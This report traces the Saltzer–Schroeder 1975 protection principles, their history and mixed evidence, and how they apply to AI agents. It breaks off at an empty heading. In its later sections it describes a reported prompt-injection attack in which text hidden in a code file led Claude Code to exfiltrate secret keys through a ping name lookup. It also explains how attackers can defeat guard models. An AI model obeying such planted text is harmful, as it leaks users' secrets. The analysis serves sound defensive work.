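# The Saltzer–Schroeder design principles and what they require of AI systems

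## The 1975 paper and its principles

The Saltzer–Schroeder design principles are rules for designing the parts of a computer system that control who or what may read, change or use its information. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published them in September 1975 in a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They listed eight principles, plus two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. The list is now standard in security teaching, and researchers apply it to AI systems that send mail, run commands and make payments for their users. For instance, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, built a protective framework for such systems on four principles, three of which come from the 1975 list.

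### Where the list came from

The principles grew out of Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT in which one large computer served many people at once and stored all their files. Its designers planned it between 1964 and 1967 and made controlled sharing of information a goal from the first specifications. Sharing makes protection hard. If users share nothing, each might as well have a private machine. The tutorial's example is an airline whose computer has to help enforce the limits on each agent's authority. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on the flight. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent, so that a police request for it goes to someone at the right level.

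Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each thing that needs protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door who knows which people have permission to enter. In this report, a protection mechanism is the hardware or software that serves as the wall, door and guard. They excluded safety catches that a user can deliberately bypass because, they wrote, these help against accidents but have little value against somebody who is trying to get through.

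The list of principles changed several times. Saltzer (1973), in a draft of *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, gave nine. The conference version of the same year had seven, and the journal version of July 1974 had five: base protection on permission, check every access, keep no secrets in the design, grant the least privilege, and make the human interface easy to use. Simplicity was on both 1973 lists but not in the journal version. It was back by October 1974, when Saltzer and Schroeder circulated a draft of the tutorial with all eight principles and asked readers to check the credits. Several of the ideas came from colleagues. For example, E. L. Glaser suggested fail-safe defaults in 1965, and Roger Needham pointed out the use of two keys in 1973.

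Saltzer admitted that the Multics team put its principles into words only once the project was under way. So the list comes from experience rather than theory, mostly the experience of people who built large shared machines in the 1960s and early 1970s.

### Why experience had to serve

Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement, meaning that no unauthorized act may succeed, whether the act is reading information, changing it or denying other people its use. A tester can check that a payroll program pays the right amounts by watching it run, but to prove that a system is secure, a designer would have to show that he has anticipated every possible threat. Normal use gives him little help, because normal users do not try improper routes, and a hole can go unnoticed. The intruder may also be a legitimate user who is allowed to run programs on the same machine.

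Trying to break into a system does not establish that it is secure either. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force from a panel of specialists chaired by Glaser, discussed "tiger teams", groups that attack a system to test it. No tiger team known to the panel had ever failed to break in. If one did fail, Anderson wrote, the only safe conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. The result depends heavily on how good the team is, and repairing the flaws it finds gives no assurance that it found them all.

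In 1975, researchers were working on construction methods that would systematically exclude flaws, but nobody had a complete method for a large general-purpose system. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered the principles instead, and claimed only that these tend to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws.

### The eight principles and the two imperfect ones

These are the eight, in the order of the tutorial, each with the reason its authors gave.

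1. *Economy of mechanism*: keep the design as simple and small as possible. Errors that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, so somebody has to look for them line by line, and that is practical only with a small mechanism.
2. *Fail-safe defaults*: start from no access and state the conditions that permit it. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to refuse a proper request, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in.
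3. *Complete mediation*: check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. The authors regarded this as the main foundation of the whole protection system. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it makes remembered results of earlier checks suspect, because authority may have changed in the meantime.
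4. *Open design*: do not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect.
5. *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, require two keys to unlock a thing. Different people, programs or organizations can then hold them, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough.
6. *Least privilege*: let every program and every user work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse.
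7. *Least common mechanism*: minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Anything shared can carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or a few.
8. *Psychological acceptability*: make the human interface easy, so that people apply the protection routinely and correctly. They make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches their own picture of what they want to protect.

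Open design was the contested principle. The argument for it is that many reviewers can examine a mechanism without weakening it, sceptical users can check for themselves that it is adequate, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Saltzer recalled that a surprising number of Multics proposals had to be reworked because they violated this principle. People used to military security objected that a secret design still makes an attack harder and, especially, increases the attacker's risk of detection. Both positions are compatible with the generally agreed minimum that secrecy may be an extra, but the protection must hold without it. This minimum applies directly to filters that scan text for hidden instructions to an AI system. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and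 two other organizations, such filters have failed against attackers who adapted their text to the defence. A designer should therefore test a filter against people who know how it works.

The two additional principles came from analysts of physical security. Under *work factor*, the designer compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. That effort is easy to calculate for a short password, but many other computer mechanisms may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. The intruder then waits for a hardware failure or looks for a programming error, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that takes.

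*Compromise recording* is the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace more elaborate prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next legitimate user will see. A computer usually suffers no such damage, and a clever attacker can erase the traces. Saltzer and Schroeder seem to have become less enthusiastic about this idea as they revised. In the 1974 draft they described such records as very valuable, but in the published tutorial they wrote that computer systems rarely use the approach, because it is difficult to guarantee discovery once an attacker has broken the security.

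### Warnings, not absolute rules

Saltzer and Schroeder ended the list by cautioning that the principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings", a caveat that later summaries can easily omit. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, which means the designer should review the design carefully to be sure that the trouble has been accounted for or is unimportant.

Multics supplies two cases, with opposite outcomes. Each file in the system had an access control list, a list of the users who could reach it and what they could do. An entry named a person, a project and a compartment (a subdivision that a user could choose when he logged in), and an asterisk matched anything. Saltzer gave this pair of entries:

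```
Smith.Inventory.*    (none)
*.Inventory.*        rw
```

The system applied the first entry that matched, so Smith had no access, while every other member of the Inventory project could read and write the file. This is protection by exclusion, which the second principle warns against. If the owner of the file misspells Smith's name, Smith matches the second entry instead and gets full access. The error may never be noticed, because everyone else's work goes on as before. Saltzer conceded the violation in a footnote. The designers kept the feature because they found the alternative, listing every member of the project except Smith, clumsy.

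The other case concerned ease of use. An early version of Multics treated a directory's default access list as a common appendix to the list of every file in that directory. Users had to sort the entries themselves, and a single change to the appendix could affect each file differently. They often made mistakes, so the designers replaced the scheme with a less flexible one that people could understand.

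A reviewer who takes the caveat seriously will ask for the reason behind each violation and judge whether it is good enough. Inconvenience was a good enough reason for Smith's entry, on a system whose owners knew the risk, but it would be a poor reason on a system where the excluded party was actively hostile. The caveat also means that a design that satisfies all eight principles may still contain a flaw, because security is a negative requirement.

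### The terms that carry over to AI systems

To apply the principles to modern AI systems, this report defines a *policy* as the set of stated rules on which actions and information flows are allowed. An authorized user, an administrator or a developer sets the policy.

A *reference monitor* is a component that checks every request against the policy before the request takes effect. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, always be in the path of a request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He illustrated these requirements with GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But when the program needed input or output, it called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always in the path.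 If the operating system is itself considered the monitor, then the monitor runs to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it several times.

Two of Anderson's requirements correspond to complete mediation and economy of mechanism on the 1975 list. Tamper resistance is not a separate principle on that list, although the other principles are of little use without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists it separately.

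The *trusted part* of a system, which security engineers call the trusted computing base, is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means that the protection depends on a component, so even a badly written component is trusted if its failure would break the protection. In an AI system, the trusted part typically includes the operating system, the sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach), the policy and the reference monitor.

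A *model* is a trained neural network, here usually a large language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. A *tool* is an interface through which the agent acts, such as a mail client, a command shell or a payment service. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of a language model and conventional software. The *action boundary* is the set of interfaces through which the agent can reach or affect protected things. It covers reading files, running commands and communicating over a network. It also covers changes to stored state, such as notes the agent saves for later sessions, because those notes can affect its later actions.

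In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Zhang and colleagues note that many classic attacks exploit a similar weakness in ordinary computers, which store programs and data in the same memory.

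*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that illustrates the terms. An attacker hid a prompt in a code file. When the agent read the file, the prompt directed it to fetch secret keys from a settings file and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Before `ping` can contact a computer by name, the machine has to look up the name on the network. The attacker had the agent put the stolen data in the name, so the lookup sent the data to a server the attacker controlled.

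The tool in this attack was the command shell, and the data crossed the action boundary in the lookup. Claude Code required a person's approval at that boundary for many commands that could send data to unknown places. Its policy allowed `ping` without approval, so the attacker did not need to bypass the check or tamper with it.

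## How the principles fared in fifty years of practice

A designer deciding how much effort to put into each principle needs to know whether the principles reduce flaws in practice, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected. Most of the available evidence, though, is about which principles people teach, cite and build into products. Such adoption is weak evidence that a principle works, since people may follow one because it is easy to apply, or drop one even though systems that ignore it keep failing.

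### Which principles survived

While working on an introductory textbook, the security writer and teacher Richard Smith compared the list with curriculum standards and twelve textbooks from the previous ten years. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) concluded that five of the eight principles still thrived, three had lapsed, and the two additional "imperfect" ones had become standard. Saltzer had already revised the list himself with Frans Kaashoek in *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009), which gave sixteen general principles and several for particular topics, including six for security.

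| 1975 principle | Smith's verdict, 2012 | Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | lapsed | kept, with "adopt sweeping simplifications" added |
| Fail-safe defaults | thriving, often as "deny by default" | kept |
| Complete mediation | lapsed | kept |
| Open design | thriving | kept, as a general principle |
| Separation of privilege | thriving, often as "separation of duty" | not among the six for security |
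| Least privilege | thriving | kept |
| Least common mechanism | thriving | kept |
| Psychological acceptability | lapsed | restated as "least astonishment" |
| Work factor | standard | absent |
| Compromise recording | standard, as logging and auditing | absent |

Least privilege is the principle that has most clearly lasted. Almost every textbook Smith reviewed included it, usually under its 1975 name. It is also the reason for `sudo` in Unix and User Account Control in Windows, which let a person use an administrator's powers for one task instead of holding them all the time. Open design kept its name too. The US National Security Agency resisted open cipher designs for decades, but it now encrypts classified information with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which came out of a public process with published tests. The newer term "deny by default" covers only access control, while the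 1975 term "fail-safe defaults" also fits safety systems. Separation of privilege has several names, but authors define them alike and use the same examples.

Least common mechanism survived because hardware became cheap. Through the 1980s, computers cost so much that users who distrusted each other had to share one. When prices fell, they bought separate machines, and Smith thinks people now practise the principle by default rather than by intention. Its popularity is therefore little evidence of its merit, and the principle could fall out of use again wherever sharing becomes cheaper.

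Economy of mechanism gave way to market pressure. A company needs improvements to sell the next version, each improvement adds complexity, and Smith saw much of the free software community caught in the same cycle. He read "adopt sweeping simplifications" as an admission that modern systems have become hopelessly complex. Smith thought psychological acceptability counted for more than it once had, but that cost concerns often overrode it. Screens for setting file permissions, for example, still required expert knowledge to predict what a change would do. "Least astonishment" is an easier standard to meet. Even passwords may meet it, since people who find them a nuisance are at least used to how they behave.

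Smith called complete mediation sensible but obsolete, and blamed distributed systems for its decline. An incoming email may pass through a packet filter, a virus scanner and a spam filter, none of which has enough information on its own to decide whether to let it in. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 1975 principle requires a check of authority on each access, not one device that can recognize every malicious message. Saltzer and Kaashoek worded the principle in a way that suits networks: for every requested action, check authenticity, integrity and authorization. The server that holds a file can do this however many filters the request passed through.

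Skipping the check has also made systems vulnerable. The computer scientist David Wagner gives examples in his lecture slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*. In NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, the server checked a client's authority only when the client first attached a directory, and then issued a token for later use. Anyone who guessed or intercepted the token could reach the files without any check. Version 1.1 of the Java libraries depended on about 70 separate calls to a security check, and a programmer who forgot one would leave the corresponding operation unprotected.

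The "imperfect" principles gained acceptance for practical reasons. Smith thought that the field now had enough experience with software vulnerabilities to estimate an attacker's effort for more than passwords and keys, though he conceded that such estimates are hard to compare. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but they take very different work. Event logging, meanwhile, had become part of every secure system. Smith explained why in *Security Design Principles*, the longer online version of his article. Engineers in the 1970s assumed that a secure computer would stay secure if people operated it correctly, but modern systems keep changing, so somebody has to keep checking them.

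The 2009 list also added *design for iteration*, meaning that designers should expect revisions, and *minimize secrets*. Secrets probably will not stay secret for long, and they are a burden to manage. Smith mentions a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that ended up with dozens of separately managed encryption keys because people had added data separation requirements piecemeal.

Standards bodies had less success with lists of their own. The OECD published one in 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 1996, and an international foundation issued "generally accepted" principles between 1996 and 1999. Smith reports that people largely abandoned these efforts, which addressed managers more than designers. A later NIST team wrote 33 technical principles, including one that organizations should isolate public systems from critical resources. A company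 that depends on internet sales cannot do this.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense tried to make vendors build systems that followed these principles. In August 1983 it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which included most of the 1975 principles. Schaefer, one of the contributors, wrote in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that it distilled what many researchers considered "the soundest proven principles and practices".

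Government evaluators graded commercial products in seven classes, which from weakest to strongest were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. From B1 upwards, a system had to enforce mandatory controls, which labelled information by secrecy and kept it from people without the right clearance, even if the owner of a file wanted to share it. The top classes also made economy of mechanism a condition of certification. According to the definitions that the National Academies reproduce, a B3 system had to exclude from its trusted part all code that was not essential to enforcing the policy, and its engineers had to work at minimizing complexity. Class A1 added formal specification and verification of the design.

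Few customers bought the resulting systems. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, tabulated 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Officials had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. That year the computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because the market was too small. Its engineers had been building a security kernel for the top class. Karger, Zurko and colleagues had designed the kernel to keep the standard interfaces and applications of Digital's existing operating systems, so incompatibility was not the obvious problem. The government had by then shifted its effort to the modest class C2, and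 a 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems.

Mandatory controls were also very hard to work with. Schaefer describes an early case, ADEPT-50, which the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. A new file took on the highest classification of any file its author had opened during the session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it. Once the author had opened a few files, often nobody else could open the new one. Later, in the US Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a system built on the standard model of mandatory security proved almost unusable for email.

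Evaluation did not produce a visible gain in security. Lipner writes that when people began to hunt systematically for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014, the American successor to the scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost. Lipner judged that the drawbacks of evaluation appeared to outweigh the benefits. He helped review the Orange Book and later created Microsoft's process for secure development, so he is well informed but also a party to the argument.

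This is good evidence against certifying ordinary products feature by feature. It is much weaker evidence against small, analysable kernels, because most of the evaluated products did not have one. Too few people used the B3 and A1 systems for a fair comparison, although Smith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) says that systems of this general type rarely gave their most demanding customers the security they wanted. The later mathematical proof of seL4, a small kernel, is better evidence about such kernels than anything in the Orange Book's record.

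Vendors and evaluators also quarrelled over wording, a risk for any designer who plans to turn principles into a checklist. IBM expected a C2 grade for its access-control product RACF and got C1. Discussion at the time centred on the lack of a safeguard to keep new files from exposing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought it would slow the system too much, but a competitor included it and passed.

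### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to another computer over a network, is a much better test case. Its server has to accept connections before it can verify who is connecting. In the original design, the process that handled each connection held superuser privilege, the unlimited authority of a Unix administrator, for the whole session. One exploitable error in that process could give a stranger control of the entire machine.

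Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two:

- An unprivileged part handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, it has no access to the file system.
- A privileged monitor does the few things that need special authority, such as checking a password. It accepts only a short list of requests, which changes with the stage of the login, and it terminates if it receives anything else. It will sign data with the server's private key, but it never hands over the key.

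The name of this technique, privilege separation, is misleading. The technique applies least privilege and is unrelated to separation of privilege, the principle in the 1975 list that calls for two keys.

The programmers changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. About 68 percent of the code, including outside libraries, then ran without special privilege. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error.

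Provos and colleagues then examined five serious flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries, and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. Some of these flaws were unknown when they built it, so they could not have designed around them. One was in a compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it. However, they analyzed known bugs and did not test the split against live attackers. An intruder confined to the unprivileged part could also still open network connections from the server or exhaust its resources. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future errors would not give an attacker extra privilege. They called this a "back of the envelope" figure, since it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code.

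An important error later turned up in the privileged part. On 1 July 2024 the security company Qualys announced, in *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)*, that an attacker could run code on OpenSSH servers on many Linux systems without logging in. Palo Alto Networks explained that the attacker would get superuser privilege because the server's privileged code runs with full authority and outside any sandbox. Programmers had fixed the same flaw in 2006, but a change in 2020 accidentally brought it back. Least privilege cannot protect code that must hold full privilege, so the only protection there is to keep that code small and inspect it, both initially and after every change.

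### Safer defaults in Windows XP

Saltzer and Kaashoek gave a new reason for fail-safe defaults, which is that most users will not change them. Microsoft had made Windows XP's defaults safer in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, which strengthened the firewall and turned on automatic updates by default. The following May, according to HITB's *Windows 15 times more resilient with XP SP2* (2005), a Microsoft manager said that machines with Service Pack 2 were 15 times less likely to catch some of the most dangerous kinds of malware.

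The figure came from Microsoft's internal analysis, and later numbers suggest a much smaller effect on infections in general. When Windows 7 was new, Silicon Republic reported that XP with Service Pack 3 had less than half the infection rate of Service Pack 2 and less than a third that of Service Pack 1. If the true values were close to those fractions, the infection rate with Service Pack 1 was about one and a half times that with Service Pack 2. The two comparisons cover different malware and different years, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a designer should not expect a fifteenfold gain.

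Infection counts are hard to interpret. Microsoft counted the computers cleaned per thousand runs of its removal tool, so the result depends on who runs the tool and what it looks for. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* reported that in 2006, 89 percent of the machines from which the tool had deleted malware ran Service Pack 2. But the tool ran mostly on such machines, and they did better once the figures were adjusted. Some years later the ranking of Windows versions reversed. TechRadar's *Windows 7 and Vista 'more at risk' to viruses than XP* gave infection rates of 3.24 percent for Vista, 2.59 percent for Windows 7 and 2.42 percent for XP. Microsoft pointed to a backlog of machines infected with a deceptive program called Rotbrow, and said that the rise in cleaned computers did not indicate how secure the operating systems were.

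A more useful comparison from Microsoft separates exposure to malware from infection. XP machines encountered about as much malware as Windows 8 machines but were six times more likely to get infected, so it's hard to explain the difference by exposure alone. But Windows 8 differed from XP in far more than its defaults, and people who kept an old system may have differed from people who bought a new one. Service Pack 2 also changed several things at once, and its automatic updates could have reduced infections by delivering repairs. Safe defaults probably helped, but we can't tell from the Windows figures how much.

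### Can anyone show that a design principle works?

A clean test of a design principle would build the same program with and without it, then have capable attackers try to break both versions. OpenSSH comes closest, because the same flaws can be traced through its old and new structures. Most other evidence consists of failures explained afterwards. For instance, *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* (2025) supports least privilege with the Internet Worm of 1988, which excess privilege helped to spread. Such cases are a biased sample, because an investigator with eight principles in mind can usually find one that the designers broke, and nobody writes a post-mortem of a system that broke the same principle and came to no harm.

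It is unclear how much of the adoption is due to the 1975 paper. *SoK* (2024), a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, found none earlier than the late 1990s, and only two that cited Saltzer and Schroeder by full title. Wagner remarks that people keep rediscovering ideas already known in 1975. This rediscovery is modest evidence for the principles, because it means engineers who were not following the list arrived at similar rules.

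The principles also need different kinds of proof. The case for least privilege is largely deductive: if a process cannot open a file, an error in that process cannot expose the file, provided that the operating system's own protection holds. That is why Provos and colleagues could make claims about flaws that nobody had found yet. A designer can therefore rely on least privilege wherever the boundary is sound, without waiting for statistics. Economy of mechanism and open design make inspection possible, but they help little until somebody competent does it. Wagner notes that the source code of Firewall-1, a commercial firewall, was open for years before anybody looked at it. Psychological acceptability can be tested by experiment, since researchers can give people an interface and count their mistakes.

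### What the list leaves out

In his slides, Wagner lists things that Saltzer and Schroeder overlooked, including privacy, recovery from failures, the cost of security, and *defence in depth*, which means independent layers of protection that an attacker has to defeat one after another. He also lists ease of use, which is hard to call an omission because it is the eighth principle. His point about cost is stronger, because work factor concerns the attacker's costs, but no principle compares the defender's spending with the value of what it protects. Wagner (2021) lists this point first in his course notes, *Security Principles*, with the example of a $10,000 firewall that guards $1,000 worth of trade secrets.

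Defence in depth has become a standard principle in its own right. Smith included it in his textbook's list, and the 2008 curriculum guidelines of two professional computing societies gave it as their only example of a security design principle. Separation of privilege requires two parties to agree before one lock opens, whereas defence in depth uses several layers of protection because the designer assumes that some will fail.

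Recent restatements keep much of the list but change the emphasis. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) asked whether the principles are still enough when developers write code with AI, and had ChatGPT assess its own code against them. In the original paper's fiftieth year, *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* again listed least privilege and restrictive defaults. It also combined access control and auditing into one principle, under which the designer defines permissions and logs every access. Saltzer and Schroeder had considered such records only as a possible substitute for prevention. The newer principle requires both, so the designer must also protect the log from an intruder who has got past the permissions.

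## Deciding what part the model plays in the protection

In Saltzer and Schroeder's picture of a guarded door in a wall, a language model can be the visitor at the door, the guard, or the valuables behind the wall. A designer has to decide which before applying the principles, because the same principle requires different things in each case.

### Three roles for a model

In most agents, the model requests actions and something else decides whether they happen. Saltzer and Schroeder called a demanding version of this arrangement *confinement*, in which a borrowed program can work on private data but cannot release it. A language model is a borrowed program for nearly everyone who uses it, because they did not write it and cannot check it, but they want it to read their mail.

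A model is a guard when the protection depends on its judgement. Some guard models read text or proposed actions and approve or reject them. Others write rules that ordinary software enforces. If an agent has nothing but its training to stop it from obeying a planted instruction, the model is also its own guard.

The model is the valuable thing when somebody wants to steal or alter its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

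One product can combine these roles. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Claude Code uses a model's assessment of each action alongside permission rules and an optional sandbox that the operating system enforces. A user who leaves the sandbox off relies more on the model as a guard, perhaps without realizing it.

How economy of mechanism applies depends on the model's role. An operating system can confine a program of any size without anyone reading the program, and it can confine a model the same way. Only the software that does the confining has to be small. When a model enforces the protection, the principle applies to the model itself, and a large language model falls far short of it.

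How least privilege applies also depends on the model's role. For a confined model, it limits the tools and data the model can reach. A guard model only has to return a verdict, so the designer can usually deny it tools, stored memory and network access. For weights, the principle limits which people and programs can read or replace the files.

Open design is harder, because here the model's roles interfere with each other. A company may keep its weights secret because they are valuable, as it does with customer records. But if the same model also serves as a guard, the secrecy of its weights can easily become part of the defence. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can only send queries from attackers who can see the model. Someone who has the weights can calculate which changes to a text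 will push the output towards what they want. Every attacker can do this when the guard is an openly published model, such as one from the Llama or DeepSeek families. Leaked weights remain useful to attackers until the developer trains and installs a different guard, which takes much longer than the minute needed to change a leaked password.

Stored weights mostly fit the 1975 principles well, because they are files with known locations and an ordinary access control system can identify who is asking for them. It is harder to control what leaks through the model's answers. Villa and colleagues argue that, under a strict definition of confidentiality, a model that protects its training data cannot be useful. For example, a classifier that reveals nothing about any single picture in its training set cannot learn to distinguish cats from dogs. They admit that this definition is overkill, since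 it treats every picture as a secret. They suggest removing private data before training, or training a separate model on it that only authorized people can use. Both are ordinary access decisions that a designer can make without knowing what the model has memorized.

### What each principle takes for granted

The principles assume that a system has properties that a shared computer in 1975 had, or nearly had, but that a learned model often lacks.

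| Principle | What it presupposes | What is missing with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | A mechanism that someone can read | Nobody can inspect a guard model line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | A list of objects, and conditions for access that someone can state | A designer can list files and tools, but not every "sensitive" fact or "harmful" act |
| Complete mediation | A fixed boundary, an identifiable requester and a stated authority relation | An agent may act by shell command or mouse click, and a request may originate in planted text |
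| Open design | A mechanism that stays strong when only a separate key is secret | A guard model has no such key |
| Separation of privilege | Two parties that do not fail together | The same text may deceive two models |
| Least privilege | A job whose needs are known beforehand | The user states the task at run time and may change it |
| Least common mechanism | Known users, whose information can stay separate | A model mixes everything in its input |
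| Psychological acceptability | Behaviour that people can predict | A model's refusals may vary with the wording |
| Work factor | A way to estimate the cost of an attack | No proof sets a minimum cost for deceiving a guard model |
| Compromise recording | A visible difference between a break-in and normal use | A deceived agent may make only calls that it has permission to make |

Several of these gaps exist because nobody has a specification of what a general-purpose model should do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined *certify* as checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete, which requires a specification to check it against. Villa and colleagues represent the missing specification as a predicate, φ(prompt, context, result), which is true when a result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. They state that φ is "not implementable", so no program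 can compute it. Usefulness is particularly hard to define. If a user asks what her next meeting is and the system replies that it is the one after her current meeting, the answer is correct but useless.

The *identifiable requester* disappears because instructions and data reach a model in one stream. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares such attacks with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which keep the command separate from the data. Developers have tried to give models a similar separation by marking some text as data or training models to give instructions priority. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and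 data on a technology that does not make one. A program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf is called a confused deputy, and the agency prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

This is a serious problem for complete mediation. Suppose that Alice's agent reads a web page and then asks to send a file. The monitor at the action boundary can verify that the request comes from Alice's agent, but not whether Alice or the page prompted it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the holder of an authorization a *principal* and made it the unit of accountability, so the log will list the request under Alice's name even if the page prompted it.

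ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that an NCSC official thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his conclusion that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough, because false data, such as the wrong account number for a payment, can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions.

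A total ban on outside instructions would also make agents much less useful, because an agent that reads a tool's documentation has to follow some of it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare this with a web page that loads additional code while it runs. Browsers allow this but restrict which scripts may run and what data they can reach. They can do so because a script normally comes from a known address, whereas the origin of an instruction in a model's input is hard to establish.

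Least privilege poses a different difficulty, because the right permissions depend on the task. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed purpose and declares the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent has no such developer. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a service where programmers track work on their code, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The system could erase the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. Or it could keep the context, which now includes page text that an outsider may have written, and try to extend the policy without letting that text influence the new policy.

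Finally, the *fixed boundary* depends on where the agent acts. A designer can apply a rule against deleting customer records to the commands a program sends to a database, but not to an agent's mouse clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning. If the designer enforces the rule in the command shell, the agent may still reach the database through another interface. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues describe a design that checks the messages sent to websites instead of the clicks, since those messages show what a click does.

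### Why a guard that is usually right is not enough

Engineers build the trusted part of a conventional system from things that behave predictably. A processor's no-execute bit, for example, marks a region of memory whose contents the processor must never run as instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what memory protection would be worth if this bit worked only with some probability, and they argue that a designer who puts a model in the trusted part faces the same problem. If a guard denies 99 percent of unauthorized requests, an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would give the attacker a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

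Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, so the guard is weaker than calculated here. But a burst of refused requests might alert somebody, which would make the whole system stronger. The 99 percent figure is only illustrative.

A developer can remove a guard model's randomness by making it always choose its most likely output, but an attacker can still search for an input that produces the wrong one. The main problem is that no bound on the attacker's chance of success exists comparable to those in cryptography. Cryptography is also probabilistic, since an attacker has a one in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts such mechanisms in the trusted part because their bounds rest on problems that mathematicians have good reason to consider hard.

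Villa and colleagues define the difference precisely. They call a system *p-complete* if its results satisfy φ with probability at least *p* when an efficient procedure that has not seen the trained model chooses the prompt and context. In their security game for an attacker who has the weights, the attacker studies the model before choosing the prompt and context, and wins if φ is false. A high score on ordinary requests is at best evidence about completeness, and it provides very little evidence about security against an attacker who searches for inputs that fail. Because no program can compute φ, nobody can automatically check the outcome in either case. The definitions show what a proof would have to establish, but they don't give designers a way to measure the security of a particular guard.

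A designer could have a second model write the policy rather than judge each request. In Conseca, a research system, a model writes rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them. Villa and colleagues call this a paradox, since one language model protects another from attacks to which both are vulnerable. That seems too harsh, because Conseca's rule-writing model is supposed to see only trusted context, so a planted instruction should not reach it. Their stronger criticism is that Conseca checks one action at a time, so a deceived agent could propose a series of harmless-looking actions that together do damage. Progent, a similar system, has an optional model that can update the rules after reading tool results. The paradox applies more clearly there, because an attacker's text in those results could lead the model to relax the rules meant to contain the attack.

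### Where to enforce the limits

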